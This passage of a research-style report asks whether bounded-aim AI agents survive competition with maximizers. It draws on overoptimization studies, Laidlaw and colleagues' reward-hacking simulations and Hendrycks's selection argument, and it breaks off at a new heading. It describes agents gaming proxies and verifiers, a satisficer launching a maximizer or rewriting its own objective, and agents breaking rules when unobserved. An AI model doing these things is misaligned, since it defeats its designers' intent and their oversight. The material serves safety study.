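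Marklund and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion about highly capable maximizers. They consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of a proxy fixed in advance. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between the result of maximizing an arbitrary goal and the result of behaving without any knowledge of the world. Random behavior is fairly safe in this model because an agent needs competence to do much damage. To stay above V, the proxy must contain at least

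(1/p) × KL(V‖v)

bits of information about what the designer really wants. Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome. The number v is the average result of maximizing an arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. The divergence treats V and v as the probabilities of two biased coins.

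If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a large collection of human feedback could hold. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, they say, and a designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Human preferences are presumably more regular than that, which would reduce the information required.

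Another theorem by Marklund and colleagues, which they call Goldilocks' Law, directly supports limiting optimization. It concerns a KL-penalized policy whose reference chooses at random among the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies turn out better than others, then however little information the designer can convey, some combination of proxy and penalty strength makes the agent do better than the best uninformed policy. The theorem establishes that a good setting exists, but a developer still has to find it, and the improvement may be small.

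Papers on these agents compare them on true performance, but customers often see something closer to the proxy. In the boat race, Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantilizer would give up about 20% of the observed score to choose among many ways of winning. A customer who judged the programs by score would buy the one that circles the lagoon instead of the quantilizer. The quantilizer's limit on optimization is a market advantage only if the customer finds out which program won the race.

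### Whether the agents stay bounded

A limit on an agent's own choices may not extend to other agents that it creates. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a satisficer may become a maximizer for this reason. Suppose the capped purchasing agent can also write and launch software. It could get boxes for under €1 by launching a cost minimizer and giving it the budget. The expected price is below the ceiling, so the acceptance rule allows this. The agent could also rewrite its own objective.

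One reply is that the rule allows the agent to launch a minimizer but doesn't favor it. An order at 95 cents is just as acceptable and takes less work, so even a small penalty for effort would lead the agent to choose the ordinary order. This reply is weaker when the price ceiling is hard to meet. If no supplier has quoted less than 88 cents and the ceiling is 85, launching a minimizer may be one of the few acceptable options. A manager who keeps lowering the ceiling to match competitors would make the problem worse.

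Aspirations with limits on both sides give more protection, because a minimizer would push the expected price below the range. Dima and colleagues also found that an agent that starts as a satisficer, with no limit at the favorable end, may acquire one as its target shrinks from step to step, and then avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. But their guarantee covers the agent's own steps, and the agent's model would have to predict correctly what a newly launched program would do.

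MIRI replies that maximizing, though it may be a good way to satisfice, is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer rarely does anything that is very unlikely under its base distribution. If human buyers hand their budget to a minimizer once in 10,000 orders, a 1% quantilizer does so at most once in 100. Competition could undermine this protection. Once many firms use minimizers, buyers commonly hand over their budgets, and a base distribution learned from recent purchases would reflect that.

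In *Embedded Agency*, an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant add that a quantilizer may build successors that don't quantilize. It selects actions by their scores and their probability under the base distribution, and neither criterion requires a new agent to quantilize.

A limit can also weaken over successive versions even when each one keeps the method. If each new version of a 10% quantilizer takes the previous version's behavior as its base distribution, the second version samples from the top 10% of the top 10%, or the top 1%, and the third from the top 0.1%, which in the thousand-action example is the single best action. A KL-penalized agent's limit weakens in the same way if its developer makes the latest version the new reference model after each round of training. Two rounds at a β of 10 have the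 same effect as one round at 5, which in the Pareto market raised the probability of the top action from about 18% to about 97%.

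## What limited optimization costs in measured performance

The performance loss of a bounded design is how much worse it does, on a stated measure, than an otherwise equal maximizer. Whether there is any loss can depend on the measure. Suppose the cost minimizer pays 88 cents a box and the capped agent pays 95, but disputes and surplus stock add 10 cents to the cost of each of the minimizer's boxes and only 1 cent to each of the capped agent's. The capped agent's boxes then cost the manufacturer 7 cents more each by invoice price but 2 cents less in total.

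A maximizer picks the option that scores highest on the proxy objective, so a bounded agent choosing from the same options cannot score higher. Exceptions occur in practice because training seldom finds the highest-scoring behavior, and a limit sometimes helps it get closer. The bounded agent can also do better than the maximizer on the true objective, as in the boat race. Predicting the outcome of competition requires both measures, because customers may see only the proxy.

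### Where true performance peaks

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked both the proxy score and the true objective as optimization increased. Their proxies were reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Developers use reward model scores to train chatbots. Measuring the true objective at every stage would have required a great many human judgments, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy model and scored the results with the gold model.

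They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the proxy model's favorite is the one the user gets. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The distance d between the optimized model and the original is the square root of the KL divergence. Taking the original model's gold score as zero, the gold score after optimization was close to

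- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. The fall is overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy so far that the true objective gets worse. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and none of the gain is left at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and about 61% of the gain is left at twice that distance. At half the peak distance, best-of-n still achieves 75% of its peak gain and reinforcement learning about 85%. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses less by stopping at half the right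 distance than by going twice as far.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, with nearly four times the sponge's proxy score and a gold score below zero. Single questions are noisier than averages, and among 30,000 answers the top one was a sentence about potholes, which had a higher gold score than the sponge. Most people would presumably prefer the sponge, so the gold model evidently has errors of its own, which the experiment can't measure.

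Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which made reinforcement learning settle closer to the original model. At any given distance from that model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true performance. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Their training method already limited how much the model could change in one step, and they could not explain why this limit seemed to prevent more overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

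If the penalty does no more than early stopping would, a bounded design has no lasting advantage over a carefully trained maximizer. A developer could train the maximizer without the penalty, measure its performance on the true objective from time to time, and stop when that performance peaks. The bounded design is safer when developers can't make those checks.

The larger model did not need a tighter limit in this experiment. With 6 billion parameters, it gave better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model before optimization and gained less from it, but the quality of both models' answers peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they cautioned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

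*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The paper describes an attempt to correct a known bias toward long answers. The correction did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that fixing known flaws in a proxy is a poor substitute for a general limit on optimization.

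How far a developer can safely optimize depends on how much data the proxy rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this. If M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K).

The limit K should therefore rise about as fast as log M. Twice as much data justifies raising K by only 0.7, and 500 times as much justifies raising it by about 6. In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and √log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold scores. The experiment selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, and no humans judged the results. If the rule holds more widely, a developer that optimizes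 harder than its rivals on the same data will improve little besides its proxy scores.

### Limits in simulated traffic and medicine

A purchasing agent acts over weeks, and its early orders affect its later options. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested limits on optimization in tasks that share this feature. Each task has a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true objective under the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimizing a proxy in a way that yields less true reward than the base policy does.

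In their traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. An agent trained only on average speed made its cars block the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely.

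Laidlaw and colleagues compared several ways of keeping an agent close to the base policy. A penalty on actions, the usual kind for chatbots, compares what the agent and the base policy do in a given situation. A penalty on occupancy compares how often they end up in each situation. The difference matters in their glucose simulator, where the agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. If the agent gives slightly less insulin every time, each action stays close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They also tried replacing the KL divergence with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which rises much faster when an agent does things the base policy almost never does.

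| True reward (higher is better) | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy maximizer, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

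These are medians of five training runs at the best penalty strength for each method. (For chatbots, penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent.) The limited agents beat the unlimited one by a wide margin in every task. But the usual KL penalty gave almost no benefit in the pandemic task and did slightly worse than the base policy in the glucose task, so whether a limit helps depends on what it restricts.

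The bottom row shows a different kind of loss. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement possible with the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the proxy left out how politically damaging some decisions were, it achieved only 11%. A rival that optimizes the same flawed proxy harder therefore threatens a bounded design less than one that finds a better objective.

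Two features of the experiment make the limited agents look better than they would in practice. First, a developer who could not measure the true reward would have trouble finding the best penalty strength. Second, the table gives only true rewards, and buyers might judge by another measure. A city that chose its traffic software by average speed, for example, would probably buy the version that blocks the on-ramps.

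The paper also includes a theorem that the penalty's strength should be proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true objective under the base policy. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the required strength by about two-thirds. A developer with a very good proxy can therefore loosen the limit considerably, which helps explain what happened with reasoning models.

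### Tests close to quantilizing and satisficing

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested inference-time pessimism, a method that resembles a quantilizer. Like best-of-n, it generates many answers and scores them with a reward model. It then accepts answers at random, with a probability that rises with the score above a threshold. However high an answer scores, the method can raise its probability above the original model's only by a limited factor, much like a quantilizer's 1/q limit. The factor depends on a setting the developer chooses. The method is called pessimistic because it allows for the possibility that very high scores may be wrong.

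One comparison of pessimism with best-of-n used three tests of mathematics and science, four reward models of different quality, and up to 8,192 answers per question. On grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking the original model's answer, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and pessimism by 12.0%.

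Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve combinations of test and reward model, and was behind by less than one point in the other four. Many of these differences were too small to be statistically significant. The comparison also used the best setting for pessimism but kept best-of-n at 8,192 answers, even though best-of-n did better with fewer answers when the reward model was weakest. Even so, pessimism barely lowered test performance when the reward model was good, and it prevented a loss when the reward model was bad. A customer who compared the two methods by reward-model score would see only pessimism's lower score, which stops rising after a certain point.

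Satisficing has been tested less. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that steers a language model's answers as it writes them. SITAlign maximizes one main objective while keeping the others above set thresholds. For example, a developer might maximize helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a certain level. Such a model satisfices only on the secondary objectives and could still overoptimize the main one, as any maximizer could. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

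Direct tests of quantilizers against maximizers seem to be rare and small. Everitt and colleagues ran one in a gridworld, a simulated world of square tiles. One, two or four tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and another appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, a standard reward-maximizing agent was spending nearly all its time on the worthless tile. The quantilizer's observed reward was similar and its true reward much higher, although it varied much more between runs. The best threshold for the quantilizer also changed with the number of good tiles, so the designer would have had to know something about the world in advance.

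No one appears to have run a comparable test of a quantilizer or an aspiration-based agent on a large commercial task. The evidence on those designs therefore comes mostly from theory, toy worlds and results for related methods such as pessimism.

### Why developers dropped the KL penalty from reasoning models

The closest case of developers giving up a limit for performance comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1 with an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), R1's training objective also included a KL penalty.

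Two months after R1 appeared, researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published a variant without the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the penalty makes sense for adjusting a model's behavior without moving far from the original, but is unnecessary for a reasoning model, which has to move a long way from its starting point. The researchers' model rose from near 0% to 50% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same starting model, with twice as many training steps.

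A quantilizer would have performed poorly in this situation. Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A 1% quantilizer can make any behavior at most 100 times as likely, so it would solve the problem at most 1% of the time. A KL penalty sets no such limit, but it penalizes divergence from the starting model, and making a 1-in-10,000 answer almost certain requires a divergence of about 9 nats. Staying close to a reference model reduces performance most when that model is bad at the task.

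The DAPO paper does not show how much dropping the penalty helped. It lists the gain from each change that raised the score from 30% with standard GRPO to 50%, but the list has no entry for the penalty. DAPO also still limits optimization in other ways. GRPO restricts how much more likely a piece of text can become in a single update, and DAPO loosened this limit from 20% to 28%, which raised the score by two points. It also introduced a penalty for very long answers, which raised the score by three points.

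*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists several projects that left out the penalty and still did well, including Xiaomi's MiMo. An experiment by one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, suggested that the penalty kept answers from growing longer and was not essential in large-scale training. But two other projects in the survey, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept the penalty and also reported large improvements.

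The most direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments that change only one part of a system. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training with and without a penalty on divergence from the reference model, using a coefficient of 0.001. With the penalty, the divergence fell rapidly toward zero in the second stage of training, and the model's score on AIME, a math competition, stopped improving much. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better results with a coefficient of 0.0001 than with 0.001. Outside mathematics, *Seg-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to pick out objects in images, also reports that a stronger penalty reduced performance.

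The effect of such small coefficients is surprising. The exact solution for a KL-penalized agent weights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty coefficient. If a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one and β is 0.001, the odds of the right answer over the wrong one rise by a factor of exp(1,000), so the penalty hardly limits the agent. The ablations may therefore have measured a quirk of the training procedure as well as a bounded aim's effect on performance. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports one such quirk in popular implementations of GRPO, which estimate the penalty in a way that systematically pushes the model in the wrong direction.

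DeepSeek corrected this error in a later model but found that the penalty still reduced performance in some areas. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) says that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. *KairosVL* (2026), which trains a model to interpret data that change over time, reports a similar difference between stages of one training process. The model performed best when the penalty was used while it learned to perceive patterns and removed while it learned to reason about them.

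As a compromise, a developer can keep the penalty but regularly replace the reference model with a more recent version. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms* includes experiments with this kind of training. Each replacement weakens the limit, so a developer could truthfully say that it trains with a KL penalty even though the penalty did little to bound the final model.

Academic researchers were still training without the KL penalty in 2026. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) omits it from its main experiments, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default method, with no KL term. Frontier developers may train differently. The DAPO researchers complained that the companies behind leading reasoning models concealed key details of their training.

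But benchmark scores may not measure the abilities a penalty preserves. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that learn one task after another. Its method includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier correct answers. Without that penalty, the model lost much of its mathematical ability. A developer that tested only the newest skill would have seen no reason to keep the penalty.

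This history only partly resembles retraining toward maximization. The published reasons for dropping the penalty are technical, and no developer reports losing customers because of it. Developers also use the penalty to keep training stable and preserve existing skills, so removing it need not mean giving up a safety measure. The case does show that a developer can easily remove a limit by setting one number to zero, and that a higher benchmark score may be reason enough to do so.

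### Do checkable answers make limits unnecessary?

Developers usually train reasoning models on tasks with verifiable answers, which weakens the case for a penalty. DAPO avoids reward models because training so often exploits their errors. It instead gives 1 point if the final answer matches the known one and −1 if it doesn't. On such a task the proxy and the true objective nearly coincide, so Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation r is close to 1 and their theorem implies a penalty close to zero.

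However, making answers checkable takes some work. DAPO used a language model to rewrite its questions so that every answer was a whole number, because software makes mistakes when it compares formulas. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. Few jobs outside mathematics and programming have answers that can be made checkable.

Even a simple scoring rule can reward the wrong behaviour. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* scores a correct answer 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one −2, so a model that can't solve a problem does better by guessing than by leaving the answer blank. A customer who relies on the model's advice might prefer "I don't know" to a guess, though guessing may be harmless in a mathematics contest. Matching the final answer also doesn't test the working. Huang and colleagues suggest that their limited method might show a clearer advantage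 if the tests also checked whether proofs were correct.

Agents that act in an environment may also be able to interfere with the check, so a rule that reliably detects a win does not guarantee that the agent won as the designer intended. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures how often different models exploit such loopholes in games, and how that rate varies with the difficulty of using the loophole. Some versions of the instructions add pressure, and the most extreme includes a warning that another model will replace the current one if it loses or plays too slowly.

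The price on a purchasing agent's invoice is as easy to verify as an answer in mathematics, but it is only a proxy for what the customer wants. Verifiability removes the need to limit optimization only if the check covers nearly everything the customer cares about.

### Costs by design and task

No study in this table let customers choose between designs, so the last column is a judgment about who could notice the difference.

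| Design | Task | Cost on the proxy | Effect on the true objective | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, from Gao and colleagues | Answering written prompts | Lower reward-model score | Better than training past the peak | Users who compare the answers |
| χ² penalty on occupancy, from Laidlaw and colleagues | Traffic control | Probably a lower average speed | −1,150 instead of −57,380 | Drivers on the on-ramps |
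| The same penalty | Insulin dosing | Probably a higher insulin bill | −47,600 instead of −599,000 | Patients and their doctors |
| Pessimism with the weakest reward model, from Huang and colleagues | Grade-school mathematics | Lower reward-model score | Accuracy up 0.9% instead of down 5.6% | Anyone who checks the answers |
| Pessimism with a better reward model | Grade-school mathematics | Lower reward-model score | Accuracy up 12.0% instead of 12.1% | Hardly anyone |
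| KL penalty, from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | Contest mathematics | AIME score stalls | About the same as on the proxy, if only the answer matters | Anyone who reads benchmark results |
| Quantilizer, from Everitt and colleagues | Gridworld | Little or none | Much higher reward, but more variable | Only someone who knows which tile is worthless |

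## How copying and fast iteration change selection

A design that performs worse becomes less common only as fast as customers and developers switch away from it. Among manufacturers that could take centuries, but a developer can copy an AI agent in minutes and replace its underlying model several times a year. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition at this speed will favor AI agents that spread at people's expense, which it calls selfish. The implications of this argument for bounded-aim agents are not obvious.

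### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and that it may be a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. To show that selection applies to AI, he uses three conditions set out by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin.

One condition for selection is variation among individuals. Hendrycks expects many AI agents instead of a single dominant system, because companies, armies and private users will adapt general models to their own needs. He also expects some to set weaker rules than others. One company might tell its agent "don't break the law", while a less responsible one might say "don't get caught breaking the law".

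The next condition, retention, requires new versions to resemble old ones. For Hendrycks, any similarity is enough. Developers meet the condition when they modify an earlier model or imitate a rival's, and even when they train a model from scratch using familiar architectures and data.

Finally, some variants must spread faster than others. Agents that are useful, or only appear useful, find more buyers. An agent built into a company's daily operations is harder to shut down than one with a simple off-switch, so it is more likely to stay in use. An agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it.

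Hendrycks expects selfish traits to win because restrictions remove options. An agent that can break the law may seldom do so, but when lawbreaking would help it and go unnoticed, it does better than an agent that always obeys. He defines selfishness as behavior that helps an agent's own information spread, often at the expense of others, so an agent can be selfish without bad intentions. One of his examples is a parasitic fluke that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it.

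Hendrycks uses two invented stories to explain why he describes AI development as natural selection, even though people decide what to build. In one, a well-funded laboratory finds a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells it at a price that discourages others from developing their own. Its researchers' intentions then shape nearly all AI agents. In the other, many companies sell many designs, and those with less capable designs copy the more capable ones. Every developer still makes choices, but those who choose restraint lose ground to those who don't, so the eventual mix of AI agents depends more on competition than on anyone's intentions. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this.

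### Breeding, retraining and cooperation

One objection is that the second story describes breeding. Dog owners have long favored docile dogs, and those dogs have spread. If customers preferred predictable agents, competition would spread them, and the market would still meet all of Lewontin's conditions, which establish that selection occurs but not which traits it favors.

Hendrycks argues that the desire for performance has so far outweighed the incentives for safety. He compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and followed explicit rules that people could inspect, with AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero was stronger and could also master Go, but its decisions were harder to explain. This is evidence about transparency, so it applies to bounded aims only by analogy. The analogy is weak because Deep Blue, though more transparent,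 was already a maximizer that searched more than 200 million moves a second for the best one.

Another difficulty concerns retention. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait z changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here w is a design's growth factor, w̄ is the average growth factor, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a design and its successor. The first term measures selection, and the second measures changes to the trait as it passes to the next generation, including those from retraining. Hendrycks values the equation because it doesn't depend on genes or biology. But it is an accounting identity, so it holds even when selection contributes almost nothing.

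To apply the equation to purchasing agents, let z be 1 for a capped agent and 0 for a cost minimizer, so that the average of z is the capped agents' market share. In the earlier example of an evenly split market, with growth factors of 0.95 and 1, the selection term lowers that share by 1.3 percentage points. If makers also retrain a tenth of the capped agents between versions, so that they go on searching below €1, the second term lowers it by a further 4.9 points. Retraining then removes the cap nearly four times as fast as selection does. The second term could also be positive, if makers were adding caps. When it is large in either direction, developers' intentions matter much more than Hendrycks's second story suggests.

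Hendrycks considers the objection that selection might produce cooperative AI, since animals often help each other. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed. He replies that helping someone in expectation of a return makes sense only while they have something to give, and people may have little to offer much more capable systems. Helping relatives wouldn't protect people either, since we are more closely related to cows than to AI. He also doubts that smarter systems would automatically become more moral. For greater intelligence to protect people in this way, the systems would have to discover moral truths by reasoning and act on them, and those truths would have to be good for people.

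In his reply about returns, he concedes a lot about the present. As long as customers pay for agents and can cancel their contracts, an agent spreads mostly by serving its customers or appearing to. The argument is much stronger for a future in which agents hold their own resources and build their own successors.

### Selfish agents need not maximize

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps an agent spread. Maximizing is a way of choosing among options, so either can occur without the other. Suppose the capped purchasing agent is so closely tied to a factory's stock records that replacing it would stop orders for a month. The factory would probably keep it, and Hendrycks could call it selfish, but it would still stop searching at the first quote under €1. A cost minimizer that the manager can delete in a minute is less selfish but still a maximizer. The fluke presumably doesn't compare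 options at all.

Two parts of his argument do threaten bounded aims. His point about restrictions also explains why a bounded agent can't beat a maximizer on proxy scores. He also argues that power-seeking helps agents spread, but a capped agent has less reason to seek power once it has met its target. At present, an agent's spread depends on whether a manufacturer renews the contract, but if it came to depend on resources the agent had gathered for itself, the cap would be a serious handicap.

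### What a copy carries

A copy can meet Hendrycks's low bar for retention by keeping an agent's capability, even if it loses the agent's aim, and this difference matters for bounded designs. The entries below cover several ways developers copy agents. They are judgments based on how each method works, not on experiments that followed a bounded aim from one agent to another.

| What the copier takes | Does capability carry over? | Does the bounded aim? |
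|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | Yes | Yes if training produced it, no if it was only in the instructions |
| The weights, followed by more training | Mostly | Only if the new training doesn't reward going past the limit |
| The model's outputs, as training data | Partly | Only as far as the outputs reveal it |
| The training recipe | Largely, with enough data and computing power | Only if the copier keeps that part of the recipe |

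The purchasing agent's €1 ceiling is an instruction, so a firm that obtained only the weights would get the agent's skill at finding suppliers and could set any limit, or none. According to tv3.lt's *Nauji „Anthropic“ DI modeliai*, a Lithuanian report from November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the same base model. Fable has safeguards that block most cybersecurity and biology tasks, and Anthropic offers it to everyone. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only vetted organizations can use it. The two products show that one set of capabilities can be sold with different limits. However, these safeguards limit which tasks a model will help with, not how hard it pursues a goal, so they are only loosely comparable to an aspiration level.

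Distillation is training a new model on another model's outputs. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that Anthropic has been working to restrict the practice, although distillers are also paying customers. Suppose a rival collects records of 10,000 orders in which the capped agent stopped at prices such as 95 or 97 cents. These records fit a rule of stopping below €1, but they may fit a rule of stopping after about a dozen quotes equally well, and a model trained on them could learn either. Nobody would notice the difference until prices rose and a dozen quotes all came in above €1. If the rival had collected only the agent's answers to mathematics problems, its model would probably have gained some mathematical skill but not the price ceiling.

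Recipes are easy to copy selectively. The DAPO researchers kept much of GRPO, including its groups of answers, and left out the KL penalty.

Copying makes it hard for a bounded design to stay competitive just by having a better underlying model, because rivals can reproduce the model's capabilities without the limits on its aims.

### From generations to years

A design that loses 5% relative to its rival each generation needs about 90 generations to fall from half of the market to 1%. Hendrycks emphasizes that the number of generations matters, not how long they take, and speculates that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. The table converts the earlier figures into time.

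| Disadvantage per generation | Five-year generations | Six-month generations | Two-week generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2,300 years | about 230 years | about 18 years |
| 5% | 450 years | 45 years | 3.5 years |
| 20% | 105 years | about 10 years | about 10 months |

The right-hand column applies only if customers choose again every two weeks. Suppose manufacturers review their purchasing agents once a year, and capped agents lose 5% of their sales relative to minimizers at each review. If developers update the models every two weeks, the disadvantage is only 0.2% per update, and the decline still takes 90 years. New versions speed up selection when they prompt customers to compare products, or when each one adds a new disadvantage for capped agents.

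New versions are frequent. Anthropic released the first Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 and version 5.2, which is 20% cheaper and up to 30% faster, in November, as tv3.lt reports. More than 80% of the company's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, according to an AFP story in TechCentral.ie. The story covered Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on October 26.

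AFP doesn't say which quarter the figure refers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that 26 days was too short to prepare full third-quarter statements for the filing, so it may refer to April through June. A larger problem with treating the figure as a measure of switching is Anthropic's growth, which AFP puts at 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. At those rates, third-quarter revenue was about 3.6 times first-quarter revenue. If every first-quarter customer had kept spending the same amount on the same models, they would have supplied only 28% of third-quarter revenue. Newer models could have earned the other 72% without any customer switching. If the figure is for the third quarter, growth could explain most of it.

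Leads in capability are short as well. AFP reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average. So if the maker of a capped agent had the best model available, it might have four months before its customers could download something about as good and write their own instructions. This lag is in performance, and an agent's limits may not spread with it, since anyone who downloads a model can also modify it.

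Where switching is easy, market shares can move quickly. Vercel, a platform for software developers, routes requests to many different models. In April 2026, open models processed 13% of the text it handled, and by August they processed more than half, TechCentral.ie reports. The odds of a closed model handling a given piece of text therefore fell from 6.7 to below 1, an average drop of at least 38% a month. At that rate, a design would fall from half of the market to 1% in less than ten months. Yet Anthropic, which makes closed models, received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. This shift was between open and closed models, so it isn't evidence about customers' demand for bounded aims, but it does show that a design can lose most of the volume in a market while its maker keeps most of the revenue.

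Generations may become even shorter as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over improving AI. Claude already helps to generate training data for new models, so one version's habits can pass to the next, much like distillation within a single company. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work, so this falls short of the future Hendrycks describes, in which AI systems redesign themselves with little human influence.

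### Where speed and copying help bounded designs

Frequent replacement can protect a bounded design from slow selection. Suppose customers compare purchasing agents every month, capped agents lose 5% relative to minimizers each time, and developers replace their models every six months. After six comparisons, the capped agents' share has fallen from 50% to 42%. Their maker then decides whether to cap the next version, which can either reverse those six months of selection or eliminate the capped design immediately.

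Easy copying can also spread improvements to bounded designs. If a developer found a limit that reduced performance as little across many tasks as pessimism did in the tests by Huang and colleagues, rivals could adopt it as easily as any other technique. A ceiling in the default settings of a popular model would reach every customer who kept the defaults.

If copying reduces variety, selection slows down. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to variation. If there are two designs and the capped agents have a small disadvantage s, their share p falls by roughly s × p × (1 − p) per generation. At an s of 5%, that is about 1.25 percentage points when the market is evenly split and 0.05 points when 99% of agents are capped. Minimizers that started with 1% of such a market would need about 90 generations to reach half of it. However,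 when competing agents all run on copies of the same model, they differ in little except their aims, so a purchasing manager will notice the seven-cent difference more easily.

A developer can also recall an agent that runs on its own servers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable and Mythos, and both models were unavailable within days of their release. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, according to tv3.lt. A developer could withdraw a minimizer just as quickly if it caused too many disputes. The developer could also bring back a discontinued capped agent if it had kept the weights and instructions, so the agent's disappearance need not be permanent. Developers cannot recall models that people have already downloaded. Control over a hosted agent would also let a developer remove the agent's ceiling for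 all customers overnight.

### An economy of competing prompts

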